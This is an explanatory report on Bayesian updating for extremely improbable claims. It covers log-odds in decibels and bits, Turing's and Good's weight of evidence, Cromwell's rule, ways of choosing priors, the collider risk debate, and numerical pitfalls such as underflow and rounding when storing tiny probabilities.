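# Bayesian updating on extremely improbable claims, with limited precision and evidence that can be faked

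## How evidence changes very small odds

Bayesian updating means revising a claim's probability in light of evidence. Bayes' rule combines how probable the claim was beforehand with how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, compared with if it is false. Statisticians mostly apply it to claims of moderate probability, such as whether a drug works or whether a batch of parts is faulty. This report covers claims that start at one in ten billion, or one in 10^100, but have evidence that looks overwhelming. The arithmetic is the same for these claims, but errors that hardly matter at moderate probabilities can determine the result.

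Suppose a woman says that she can name random digits before a machine generates them, and a listener puts the odds at ten billion to one against. She then names twelve digits in a row correctly, which a guesser would manage once in 10^12 attempts. If guessing is the only alternative considered, Bayes' rule now puts the odds at about a hundred to one that she has the ability. Most people would suspect a trick instead, such as a hidden earpiece.

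### The rule in odds

The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial. A probability of 1/5 means odds of 1/4; for very small numbers odds and probability are nearly the same thing. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from his wartime codebreaking that stayed secret for decades, called Bayes' rule the "factor principle" and put it in this form:

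> posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The woman gets twelve digits right with probability 1 if she can do what she says, and with probability 10^-12 if she is guessing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10^12, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 10^-10 gives posterior odds of 100.

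If H is the claim and E is the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), where the upright bar means "given". The same theorem holds for the denial of H, with the same denominator P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), as Jaynes points out in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), and shows that the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Good remarks in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) that in a criminal trial the probability of the exact evidence, given guilt or given innocence, is often below 10^-100. Nobody can judge such numbers one at a time, but a juror may well be able to judge how many times larger one is than the other.

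Turing's own example starts from a very small prior. Three messages in an unfamiliar cipher each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, which may be a rule of the cipher. Turing put the prior probability of this rule at about one in five million: 1/500 for there being any such rule about two neighbouring letters, 1/15 for its applying to those two positions, and 1/676 for its requiring that particular pair. He admitted that the first two figures were guesses. If the rule holds, all three messages are certain to show the pair. If there is no rule and the letters are random, the probability is 1/676^3, or about one in 309 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 309 million, and the posterior odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule, a probability of about 98%.

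Turing then called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because he had compared only two theories. The pair might hold for only one day's traffic, or the cipher might be a simple substitution in which VG stands for a common pair such as TH. Such possibilities make three VGs more probable without the rule, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The ratio's denominator is the probability of the evidence averaged over every way the claim could be false, weighted by how probable each way is. Pure luck is only one of those ways, so a calculation that counts only luck can be wrong by many powers of ten.

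### Decibels and bits

Multiplying long strings of large and small factors is awkward, so Turing and his colleagues worked with logarithms, which add. Turing's colleague Good states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds", where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Turing named the unit for base-10 logarithms the ban, after the town of Banbury, where the printed sheets for the work came from, and a tenth of it the deciban. Jaynes calls the deciban a decibel (dB). A value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or of a likelihood ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of 10. The other common unit is the bit, a factor of 2, which is 3.01 dB.

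| Odds on the claim | Decibels | Bits | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-100 | −1000 | −332 | 10^-100 |
| 10^-10 | −100 | −33.2 | one in ten billion |
| 2^-20 | −60.2 | −20 | about one in a million |
| 10^-6 | −60 | −19.9 | one in a million |
| 1 to 10 | −10 | −3.3 | 9% |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 100 to 1 | 20 | 6.6 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 60 | 19.9 | 99.9999% |

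On this scale, the digit-naming case is simple addition. The claim starts at −100 dB. Each correct digit is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, so it adds 10 dB, and twelve correct digits bring the total to +20 dB. Turing's cipher example starts at −67 dB, gains 28.3 dB from each of three messages, and ends just under +18 dB.

Strong evidence can still leave an improbable claim unlikely. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of an HIV screening test in a population where one blood donor in 100,000 carries the virus. (The page gives no source for the figures.) The test is positive for 99.7% of carriers and 0.2% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 500, or 27 dB. Adding this to the prior of −50 dB gives −23 dB, so a donor who tests positive has about one chance in 200 of being infected.

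The decibels from two pieces of evidence can be added only if the two are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, the second counts only for what it adds once the first is known. Turing illustrates the addition with invented statistics about a man who may have died of heart failure. Dying in bed adds 4.3 dB, having a father who died of heart failure adds 3.8, and having a ground-floor bedroom adds 10. With a prior of −6 dB, the total is 12.1 dB, or odds of about 16 to 1 for heart failure. But a man with any long illness might sleep downstairs because he cannot manage the stairs, and might die in bed because he is ill. Adding the full 14.3 dB for bed and bedroom would then count some of the same evidence twice.

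Jaynes and Good both say that one decibel, a change in the odds by a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. This psychological claim has little support. The Cultural Cognition Project notes in *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* that Turing had no evidence for it beyond the codebreakers' experience. Jaynes argues more convincingly that the decibel scale separates numbers that look alike as probabilities. Most readers see little difference between 0.999 and 0.9999, but on the decibel scale these are about 30 dB and 40 dB, which are plainly different amounts of evidence.

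Equal steps on the decibel scale represent equal amounts of evidence, because the same observation ought to count for the same amount wherever one starts. But decisions also depend on the starting point, so the equal spacing can mislead. A reader commenting on Arbital's page argues that going from 10^-100 to 10^-99 matters far less than going from 1% to 10%, though both steps are about 10 dB.

### Large updates are ordinary

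People receive amounts of evidence comparable to a hundred decibels all day. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a simple demonstration in which someone tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the exact sequence of heads and tails. That sequence had a prior probability of 2^-20, or one in 1,048,576, yet the person who wrote it down readily believes it occurred. The same is true of a hundred tosses, for which the prior is about 10^-30.

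Suppose a notebook records one of about a million equally likely sequences of coin flips. There is a 1% chance of an error somewhere in the record, and every wrong sequence is equally probable when an error happens. If the coin really gave the recorded sequence, the notebook shows it with probability 0.99. If the coin gave some other sequence, the notebook shows this one only if an error happens to produce it, which has a probability of about 0.01 in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100 million, or 80 dB, which raises the odds that the coin gave this sequence from about one in a million to 99 to 1. The 1% chance of error limits the final confidence to 99%, but it does not prevent this large update.

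Mark Xu's essay *Strong Evidence is Common* gives the example of a stranger introducing himself. The prior odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. After he says "Mark Xu", the other person would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. The likelihood ratio from hearing him say it must therefore be 20 million, which is about 24 bits or 73 dB. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think.

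Commenters on Xu's essay objected, and one of them, Duncan Sabien, denied outright that a bare assertion could be worth 24 bits. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the essay, makes the better objection. Its author answers "no" when asked whether he is evil, and the parody, starting from odds of one to ten that a person is evil, counts that answer as about one bit of evidence. Both cases fit the rule that an assertion is strong evidence when people would seldom make that exact assertion falsely, however easy it is to say. Someone giving a false name has a million names to choose from, so if one person in twenty lied about their name, a particular false name would still turn up only once in 20 million introductions. Someone hiding malice will always answer "no", so that answer is weak evidence.

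Two equally improbable reports can therefore deserve very different treatment. Another commenter would accept the name "Mark Xu" but be suspicious of "Lee Kuan Yew", Singapore's first prime minister, because a joker is much more likely to pick that name. The same commenter quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who distinguishes the unlikely from the "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^-68, but a dealer who reports a jumbled order gives no cause for doubt. If the pack comes out in perfect order, suit by suit, the natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled it. The coin and the name "Mark Xu" are easy cases because no rival explanation favours the particular sequence or name. The woman with the digits is a harder case because trickery would produce exactly the performance she gave.

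Good reports a theorem of Turing's that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Suppose a fair die is wrongly thought to be loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds on loading and any other number multiplies them by 4/5, so the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. A false claim therefore can't gain a factor of 10^12 more than once in 10^12 trials on average, because the expected factor would then exceed 1. Someone who sees 120 dB of evidence (a factor of 10^12) for a false claim has either been extremely unlucky or calculated it with the wrong probabilities.

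### Cromwell's rule

Enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero, but not a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, compares a musician and a drunk who each claim a skill, in the drunk's case predicting coin flips, and who both pass their tests. Both claims become more credible, but the musician's remains more credible than the drunk's. Ten correct predictions by the drunk would provide 30 dB of evidence, raising a listener's odds on his claim from −100 dB to −70 dB. A listener who had considered the claim impossible would still give it a probability of zero, even after ten thousand correct predictions.

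Cromwell's rule forbids assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Its probability can be as low as one in a million, but if it is zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not raise it. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), Lindley suggested that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable", although the ordinary laws of probability permit them.

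On the log-odds scale, a probability of 0 is minus infinity and a probability of 1 is plus infinity, so adding a finite number of decibels of evidence can't move a reasoner away from either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a reasoner who starts from finite log odds also can't reach infinite certainty after a finite number of observations.

Cromwell's rule forbids a prior of zero but sets no minimum above it, so some priors obey the rule in form only. Yudkowsky observes that odds of one to a googolplex (10 to the power 10^100) work much as zero does, because no human could ever take in enough evidence to offset them. This emerged from the case of Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises a vast good in return for five dollars.

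### Digits, memory and the channel

So far the reasoner has had exact numbers, perfect recall and a clear view of the facts, but real reasoners have none of these. A person or machine keeps a probability to a limited number of digits, so a small enough probability cannot be distinguished from zero. Memory is also limited, and a reasoner with only a few belief states (the distinct internal conditions it can be in) cannot keep a running total of everything it has seen.

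The evidence channel is everything between the fact and the reasoner's record of it, such as instruments, witnesses, reports, senses, and memory. It can fail by accident, or someone can spoof it by deliberately making it deliver evidence that the facts did not produce. The 120 dB from the twelve digits is a nominal likelihood ratio, calculated as if neither could happen. The effective likelihood ratio allows for both and can be smaller by many powers of ten, as Jaynes argued about reports of telepathy experiments.

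## Choosing a prior for a claim that seems almost impossible

The listener in the digit-naming example started at −100 dB, a figure this report has not yet justified. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but here there are no accepted cases to count. The choice matters because twelve correct digits take a listener from −100 dB to +20 dB, but a listener who starts at −200 dB only gets to −80 dB.

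### Imagining enough evidence

In 1950 Good proposed a method he called the device of imaginary results. The reasoner imagines a test of the claim, decides how much favourable evidence would bring them to even odds (0 dB), and then applies Bayes' rule in reverse, dividing the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the prior odds. Someone who would need 70 dB of evidence to reach even odds must have a prior of −70 dB.

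*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) works through Good's example of testing a claim of extrasensory perception (ESP) by having a person guess random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess adds 10 dB of evidence for ESP. Someone who would think ESP more likely than not after twenty correct guesses in a row, but not after three, has prior odds between 10^-20 and 10^-3, or −200 dB and −30 dB. Imagining other results can narrow the range.

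Jaynes took up the device in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook. He argues that people have a feeling for plausibility only near 0 dB (even odds). Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 10^-8 and 10^-12, but most people can say whether a given run of successes would leave them puzzled. The imagined evidence should stop when they reach that puzzled state, because if it continued until they believed the claim, they would be judging another extreme probability, this time close to 1.

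In his section on *Extrasensory perception*, Jaynes imagines a Mr Smith who says he can guess numbers from one to ten that other people have written down. After one or two correct guesses, Jaynes would call him lucky. After four he still wouldn't believe him, so his prior must be below −40 dB. He thinks he would begin to take the idea seriously after about ten, which gives a prior of −100 dB. Other people might persuade him to move this figure by 10 dB, or perhaps 30 dB, but not much more. A margin of 30 dB either way runs from 10^-13 to 10^-7, so this method gives only a rough prior.

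Jaynes then says that he would not believe in Mr Smith's ESP even after 1,000 correct guesses, because other explanations, such as a trick, start much higher than ESP, perhaps at −60 dB, and correct guesses support them too. He still keeps −100 dB for ESP, although working backwards from the 1,000 guesses would seem to imply a prior below −10,000 dB. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, he explains that the device works for any state of knowledge one chooses to imagine, including one in which ESP and chance are the only possibilities.

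This is legitimate because allowing for tricks changes what we should conclude from the evidence, but not the prior for ESP. Suppose ESP has a prior of 10^-10 and a trick has a prior of 10^-6, with chance taking nearly all the rest. Ten correct guesses are certain under ESP or a trick and have a probability of 10^-10 under chance. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence gives 10^-10 for ESP, 10^-6 for a trick and 10^-10 for chance. ESP and chance are now equally probable, as the device requires, but a trick is 10,000 times more probable than either. The device fails only if the reasoner lets suspicions of trickery affect the imagined test, and so demands far more evidence than chance alone would require.

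The method also needs a rival explanation under which the probability of the imagined evidence can be calculated. Guessing digits is ideal for this. Jaynes sets his readers harder exercises, such as finding how strongly they believe that dinosaurs still live in remote places, or that Julius Caesar existed. For these, the reader has to invent a situation with a single alternative and data whose probability under it can be calculated. The more artificial the situation, the harder it is to know what one would feel in it.

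Some statisticians consider working backwards cheating, because a researcher could pick a prior that gives the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues report the reply that the method does not require this, and they use the method to open a prior to criticism. For example, given a clinical trial with a statistically significant result, they work out how sceptical someone would have to be beforehand to remain unconvinced, then ask whether existing knowledge supports that much scepticism. Good's own defence was that Bayes' theorem only requires probabilities to be consistent with each other, so it doesn't matter which a person judges first.

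*A very short guide to IOI* (2021), a summary of a general framework for statistical inference, argues against working back from a final probability to a prior. It says that Bayes' theorem plainly applies to drawing balls from an urn or spinning a wheel, and that using it elsewhere relies on an analogy with such cases. People who rejected that analogy and reached their final probabilities some other way are not entitled to rely on it to work back to a prior. The objection is sound, but it affects only people who would refuse to use Bayes' rule to get from a prior to a final probability for the same claim.

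*Addendum on Statistical Inference and ESP*, a supplement to a mathematics textbook for computer scientists, raises a harder problem. If a very low prior is the right defence against ESP experiments, the same method must apply to every experiment, including those that nobody finds questionable. Every research paper would then have to state and justify a prior. An important result is usually surprising, so its prior should be fairly low, but not so low that the data can't support the result. The device provides no principle for choosing such a prior, because it measures only how strongly a person disbelieves something, not whether the disbelief is reasonable.

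### Counting the bits in a description

The complexity penalty is an attempt at such a principle, halving a hypothesis's prior for each additional bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe has a prior of 2^-20, about one in a million, and needs 60 dB of evidence to reach even odds. One that takes 332 bits has a prior of about 10^-100 and needs 1,000 dB.

The halving comes from a thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, described in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field. Solomonoff asked how likely a universal computer, one that can run any program, would be to produce a given output if coin flips determined each bit of the program. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^-20, and each extra bit halves that probability because one more flip has to land the right way. An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest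 program that produces it.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a prior built on this measure follows two old principles: Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and a principle of Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the facts. The prior gives complicated hypotheses little weight, but it gives every hypothesis that a program can express more than zero, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule. If no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to no more than 1, even though there are infinitely many programs.

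The relevant length is that of a full formal description, which can be very different from the length of a sentence in English. Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program simulating Thor's mind would be far longer than one simulating Maxwell's equations. He reasons similarly about a mugger who offers to save 10^100 lives with powers from another universe. A full description would have to include that universe's laws and the mugger's motives. Yudkowsky supposes that this would take more than 332 bits, which gives a prior below 10^-100. The number of lives adds little to the length, since even a googolplex has a short definition. He would therefore add a leverage penalty, which lowers the prior in proportion to the number of people affected.

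The 332 bits are a guess, because nobody has written the mugger's program. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every hypothesis. Writing a 332-bit program for a hypothesis shows that its prior should be at least about 10^-100, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found one.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A program written for one universal computer will run on another if it is preceded by a translator of fixed length. With enough data, this fixed difference stops mattering to predictions. For a single claim, though, a 100-bit translator could change the prior by a factor of up to 2^100, or 301 dB, three times Jaynes's figure for ESP. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Tom Sterkenburg argues that there is no universal prior and that every prior expresses assumptions that can't be justified absolutely. He also doubts that Solomonoff's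 approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor.

The complexity penalty is best justified when a claim picks one item from an agreed list. Specifying one of a million equally eligible names takes about 20 bits, and that number hardly depends on the description language. The penalty is less well justified for a claim that ESP exists, because there is no agreed list of possible laws of nature.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

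Very small probabilities often come from an expert's calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event, the probability that a reader should use is:

> P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10^-9. The reader thinks that one in 1,000 arguments like the report's is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-3. The case where the argument is sound adds 10^-9 × 0.999, or about 10^-9, to the reader's probability. The case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

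One flaw in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. Besides arithmetic errors, a calculation can rest on a wrong theory or an incomplete model. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

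When the report's figure is 10^-9, doubt about its argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. At moderate probabilities, a mistake may be just as likely to have made the figure too high as too low. Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates the effect of doubt on extreme figures with an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Only good information can justify moving far from what the reader would have thought without the model, which is roughly 50%, so if the model contains a bug, the reader is back to that estimate.

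The result therefore depends heavily on P(X | flawed), the probability of X if the argument is flawed. In the table, the calculated probability stays at 10^-9 and the other two figures vary.

| P(flawed) | P(X given flawed) | P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |

In the last row, the chance of a flaw makes no difference. The formula corrects a prior that came from an argument, but it requires a second prior for the case where the argument is flawed, and the reader has to get that one some other way.

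### The collider debate

Physicists and their critics had this dispute over two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some feared that collisions might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The standard reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused the same kind of collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars are still there.

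An influential analysis for RHIC used this argument to put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The safety case did have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could observe a world in which the Earth had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below 10^-12 per year.

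The LHC debate produced even smaller numbers. Alexander mentions two forum commenters who used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk at one in 3 × 10^22 and one in 10^25. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. Such a figure can be the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, but it can hardly be anyone's overall probability, which must also allow for a flaw in the argument. Even if the argument had one chance in a trillion of being flawed, and a flaw left one chance in a trillion of disaster, the overall probability of disaster would be about 10^-24.

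The simple argument did have a flaw. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Alexander concludes that nobody should have been more than 99% sure of the simple argument, so it could lower the probability of disaster by a factor of 100 at most. Mangano and Steven Giddings had meanwhile built a stronger case with several layers. They argued that black holes would quickly evaporate, and that any that didn't could not shed their electric charge. Even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars such as white dwarfs would still show that such collisions don't produce black holes able to consume the Earth quickly.

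Layering several arguments for safety helps because a disaster requires all of them to fail. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments about the same collisions share some physics, so the real gain is smaller.

Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so keeping the expected deaths below 1,000 would require a probability of disaster below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, then the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | flawed), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, though they admitted that hardly anyone knows what the value should be.

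Their caution about flaws is better supported than their reluctance to go below 0.15%. In both known cases, someone repaired the argument and the conclusion still held. Two cases can't establish a rate, but there is a reason to expect this result. A flaw in a proof of safety removes a reason for confidence but doesn't provide a mechanism for disaster, and a strangelet disaster would need several unproven things to be true together. Someone who puts P(X | flawed) at 10^-6 on those grounds, and P(flawed) at 10^-4, gets a total of about 10^-10. That reasoning may also be flawed, so the formula applies to it too.

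### A floor under every probability

If any argument can be wrong, one might set a floor below which no probability may go. The record of human confidence seems to support this. According to *Probability and Predictions*, people who claim only one chance in 100,000 of being wrong about a trivia question are wrong 15% of the time, and those who claim one in a million are wrong 5% of the time. One forum writer caps their confidence in any single piece of knowledge at around 60 decibans, because no belief can be more reliable than the memory and reasoning that support it. They call this figure an impression and have not calculated it. A ceiling of 60 decibans on a belief means a floor of about 10^-6 on the probability that it is false.

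Yudkowsky agrees that he could not make an astronomical number of statements and be wrong only once. But he objects that he can't raise the probability of every statement for this reason, because his prior would then "sum to more than 1". Thirty coin flips can produce about 1.07 billion sequences, and exactly one of them will occur. Giving each sequence a probability of at least 10^-6 makes the total more than 1,000. A minimum of 10^-6 can apply to at most a million mutually exclusive possibilities, and if it applies to that many, no probability is left for any others. Ord and colleagues make the related point, which they credit to Yudkowsky, that running a lottery would be impossible if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

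Yudkowsky says a hypothesis must meet some condition before worries about overconfidence apply to it, but he doesn't state the condition. Alexander's treatment of lotteries suggests one. Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, so his chance of winning is 10^-9. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. P(Bob wins | flawed) is therefore also 10^-9, as in the last row of the table, and his overall chance of winning stays the same. A claim X has a floor of P(flawed) × P(X | flawed) when a large share of the probability would go to X if the reasoning failed. If the probability would instead spread evenly over a billion alternatives, each would get a billionth of it, and the floor would be too low to matter.

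The same experiment can contain both kinds of claim. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of thirty flips with probability 9.3 × 10^-10. If there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads, the probability of thirty heads in a row rises to about 10^-6, a thousand times higher, because a two-headed coin always produces that sequence. The probability of any particular mix of heads and tails, in a given order, stays at about 9.3 × 10^-10, and the probabilities of all sequences still add up to 1.

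We can test Jaynes's prior of −100 dB for Mr Smith by splitting it into two judgments. A strong argument against ESP is that it doesn't fit known physics, and few people could claim that the chance of this argument being wrong is as low as 10^-10. But even if ESP exists, Mr Smith might not have it. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that at least one person can guess numbers perfectly and, if so, one chance in a million that a given person who claims the ability has it. The prior for Mr Smith is then 10^-10, or −100 dB, although neither judgment is nearly as extreme. Someone who thinks −100 dB is too low can say which of the two figures they would raise.

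## Storing and updating tiny probabilities with limited digits

A reasoner has to store a prior of −100 dB in a limited number of digits before updating it on evidence. Rounding can reduce the stored probability to zero, often without warning, so that an improbable claim is treated as impossible. The kind of error depends on whether the reasoner stores the probability in equal steps, the probability in floating point, or the log odds.

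### Equal steps from 0 to 1

The simplest format, fixed point, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps. Sixteen bits give 65,536 values, about 1.5 × 10^-5 apart. A prior of 10^-6 is closer to 0 than to the first step above it, so it is rounded to 0, and by Cromwell's rule no evidence can ever raise it. This rounding is accidental, though some writers recommend treating very small probabilities as zero on purpose.

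A probability can also round to 0 partway through a series of updates. Suppose a claim starts at −30 dB, and the reasoner receives 40 dB of evidence against it and then 60 dB in its favour. The correct result is −10 dB, or 9%. In 16-bit fixed point, the evidence against the claim lowers its probability to 10^-7, which rounds to 0, and the later 60 dB cannot raise it again. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 99.9% and then falls to the correct 9%. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, so a result that changes with the order is a sign of this fault.

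The same thing happens at the top of the range, where 1 − 10^-6 rounds to 1 and no evidence against the claim can lower it. Adding bits moves the limit but doesn't remove it. With 32 bits the step is 2.3 × 10^-10, which is still too coarse to store the prior of 10^-10 that Jaynes gave Mr Smith's ESP. A prior of 10^-100 would need about 332 bits.

### Floating point

Floating point works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits of a number and others for its exponent. Most computers use a 64-bit version called double precision, and programmers call such a number a double. Tschiatschek, Reinprecht and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters*, give its layout: one bit for the sign, 52 for a fraction and 11 for an exponent. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

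> ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 1023)

A double-precision number stores 10^-100 as accurately as 0.2, because it keeps about 16 significant decimal digits for values down to about 2 × 10^-308. Smaller values lose digits, and those below about 5 × 10^-324 become 0, which is called underflow.

Few people would choose a prior that small, but the probability of a long record of evidence is often smaller. Suppose someone records 1,200 coin flips, of which 720 are heads. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 2^-1200, or about 10^-361. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time produces it with probability 0.6^720 × 0.4^480, or about 10^-351. The likelihood ratio is about 3 × 10^10, which is 105 dB in favour of the biased coin. If a program calculates the two probabilities before dividing, both underflow to 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. That failure is obvious, but if only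 one probability had underflowed, the program would have returned a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity, which could be mistaken for proof.

Doubles are also packed much more closely near 0 than near 1. Just below 1 they are about 1.1 × 10^-16 apart, so 1 − 10^-17 rounds to exactly 1, while 10^-17 is stored to full precision. A program that stores a claim's probability as 10^-17 can keep updating it. If the program instead stores the probability that the claim is false, it stores 1, and subtracting that from 1 to recover the claim's probability gives 0, which Bayesian updating cannot change.

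### Log odds

Log odds can precisely represent probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A probability of 10^-17 is −170 dB and 1 − 10^-17 is +170 dB, and a double stores either value to about 16 digits. Each update is an addition, which avoids the underflow that can come from multiplying many small numbers.

| Belief | 16-bit fixed point | Probability in a double | Log odds in a double |
|---|---|---|---|
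| 10^-6 | 0 | 10^-6 | −60 dB |
| 10^-100 | 0 | 10^-100 | −1,000 dB |
| 10^-400 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 dB |
| 1 − 10^-6 | 1 | 1 − 10^-6 | 60 dB |
| 1 − 10^-17 | 1 | 1 | 170 dB |

Log odds compare a claim with its denial. For several rival hypotheses, the reasoner can instead score each one by adding the logarithm of its prior to the logarithm of the probability it gives the evidence. To convert base-10 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, the reasoner raises 10 to each score and divides each result by their total. But 10^-361 underflows, which brings back the problem that logarithms were supposed to remove.

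The usual remedy is a step called log-sum-exp, which takes out the largest score first. If the scores are s1, s2 and so on, and m is the largest of them, then

> log(10^s1 + 10^s2 + …) = m + log(10^(s1 − m) + 10^(s2 − m) + …)

The two sides are equal because 10^m is a factor of every term on the left. The largest term on the right is 10^0, or 1, so the sum there can't underflow. Any term that still underflows is over 300 powers of ten smaller than the largest, too small to affect the sum. Subtracting the logarithm of the left-hand sum from each score gives the logarithm of that hypothesis's probability.

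Here is the calculation for the 1,200 flips, with a third coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a prior of one in a million for each biased coin.

| Coin | Prior | Score | Score minus largest | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.999998 | −361.24 | −4.49 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| 60% heads | 10^-6 | −356.74 | 0 | 0.99997 |
| 70% heads | 10^-6 | −368.51 | −11.77 | 1.7 × 10^-12 |

The reasoner should keep storing the scores rather than the posteriors. If a hypothesis is 10^400 times less probable than the leading one, its posterior underflows to 0, but its score remains intact, so later evidence can still raise its posterior.

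### Evidence smaller than the rounding step

Log odds also need rounding, which can discard weak evidence. Suppose a reasoner records beliefs to the nearest decibel, roughly the smallest change that Jaynes and Good thought a person could notice. A claim stands at −100 dB, and the reasoner makes an observation worth 0.4 dB, meaning that it is about 10% more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The new total, −99.6 dB, rounds back to −100. After 1,000 such observations, the recorded value is still −100 dB, although the evidence adds up to 400 dB and the correct total is +300 dB.

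Numerical analysts call it stagnation when updates are too small to change a stored number. *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding in the numerical solution* (2020), a study of computer simulations of heat flow, gives the general rule that adding a number smaller than half the gap to the next storable value changes nothing. The simulated temperature can stop changing because each time step would change it by less than half that gap.

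Rounding can even move a belief the wrong way. Suppose 600 observations each favour a claim by 0.4 dB and 200 each count against it by 0.6 dB. Together they favour it by 240 − 120 = 120 dB. On the 1 dB grid, each favourable observation rounds to 0 and each unfavourable one to 1 dB, so the stored belief falls by 200 dB.

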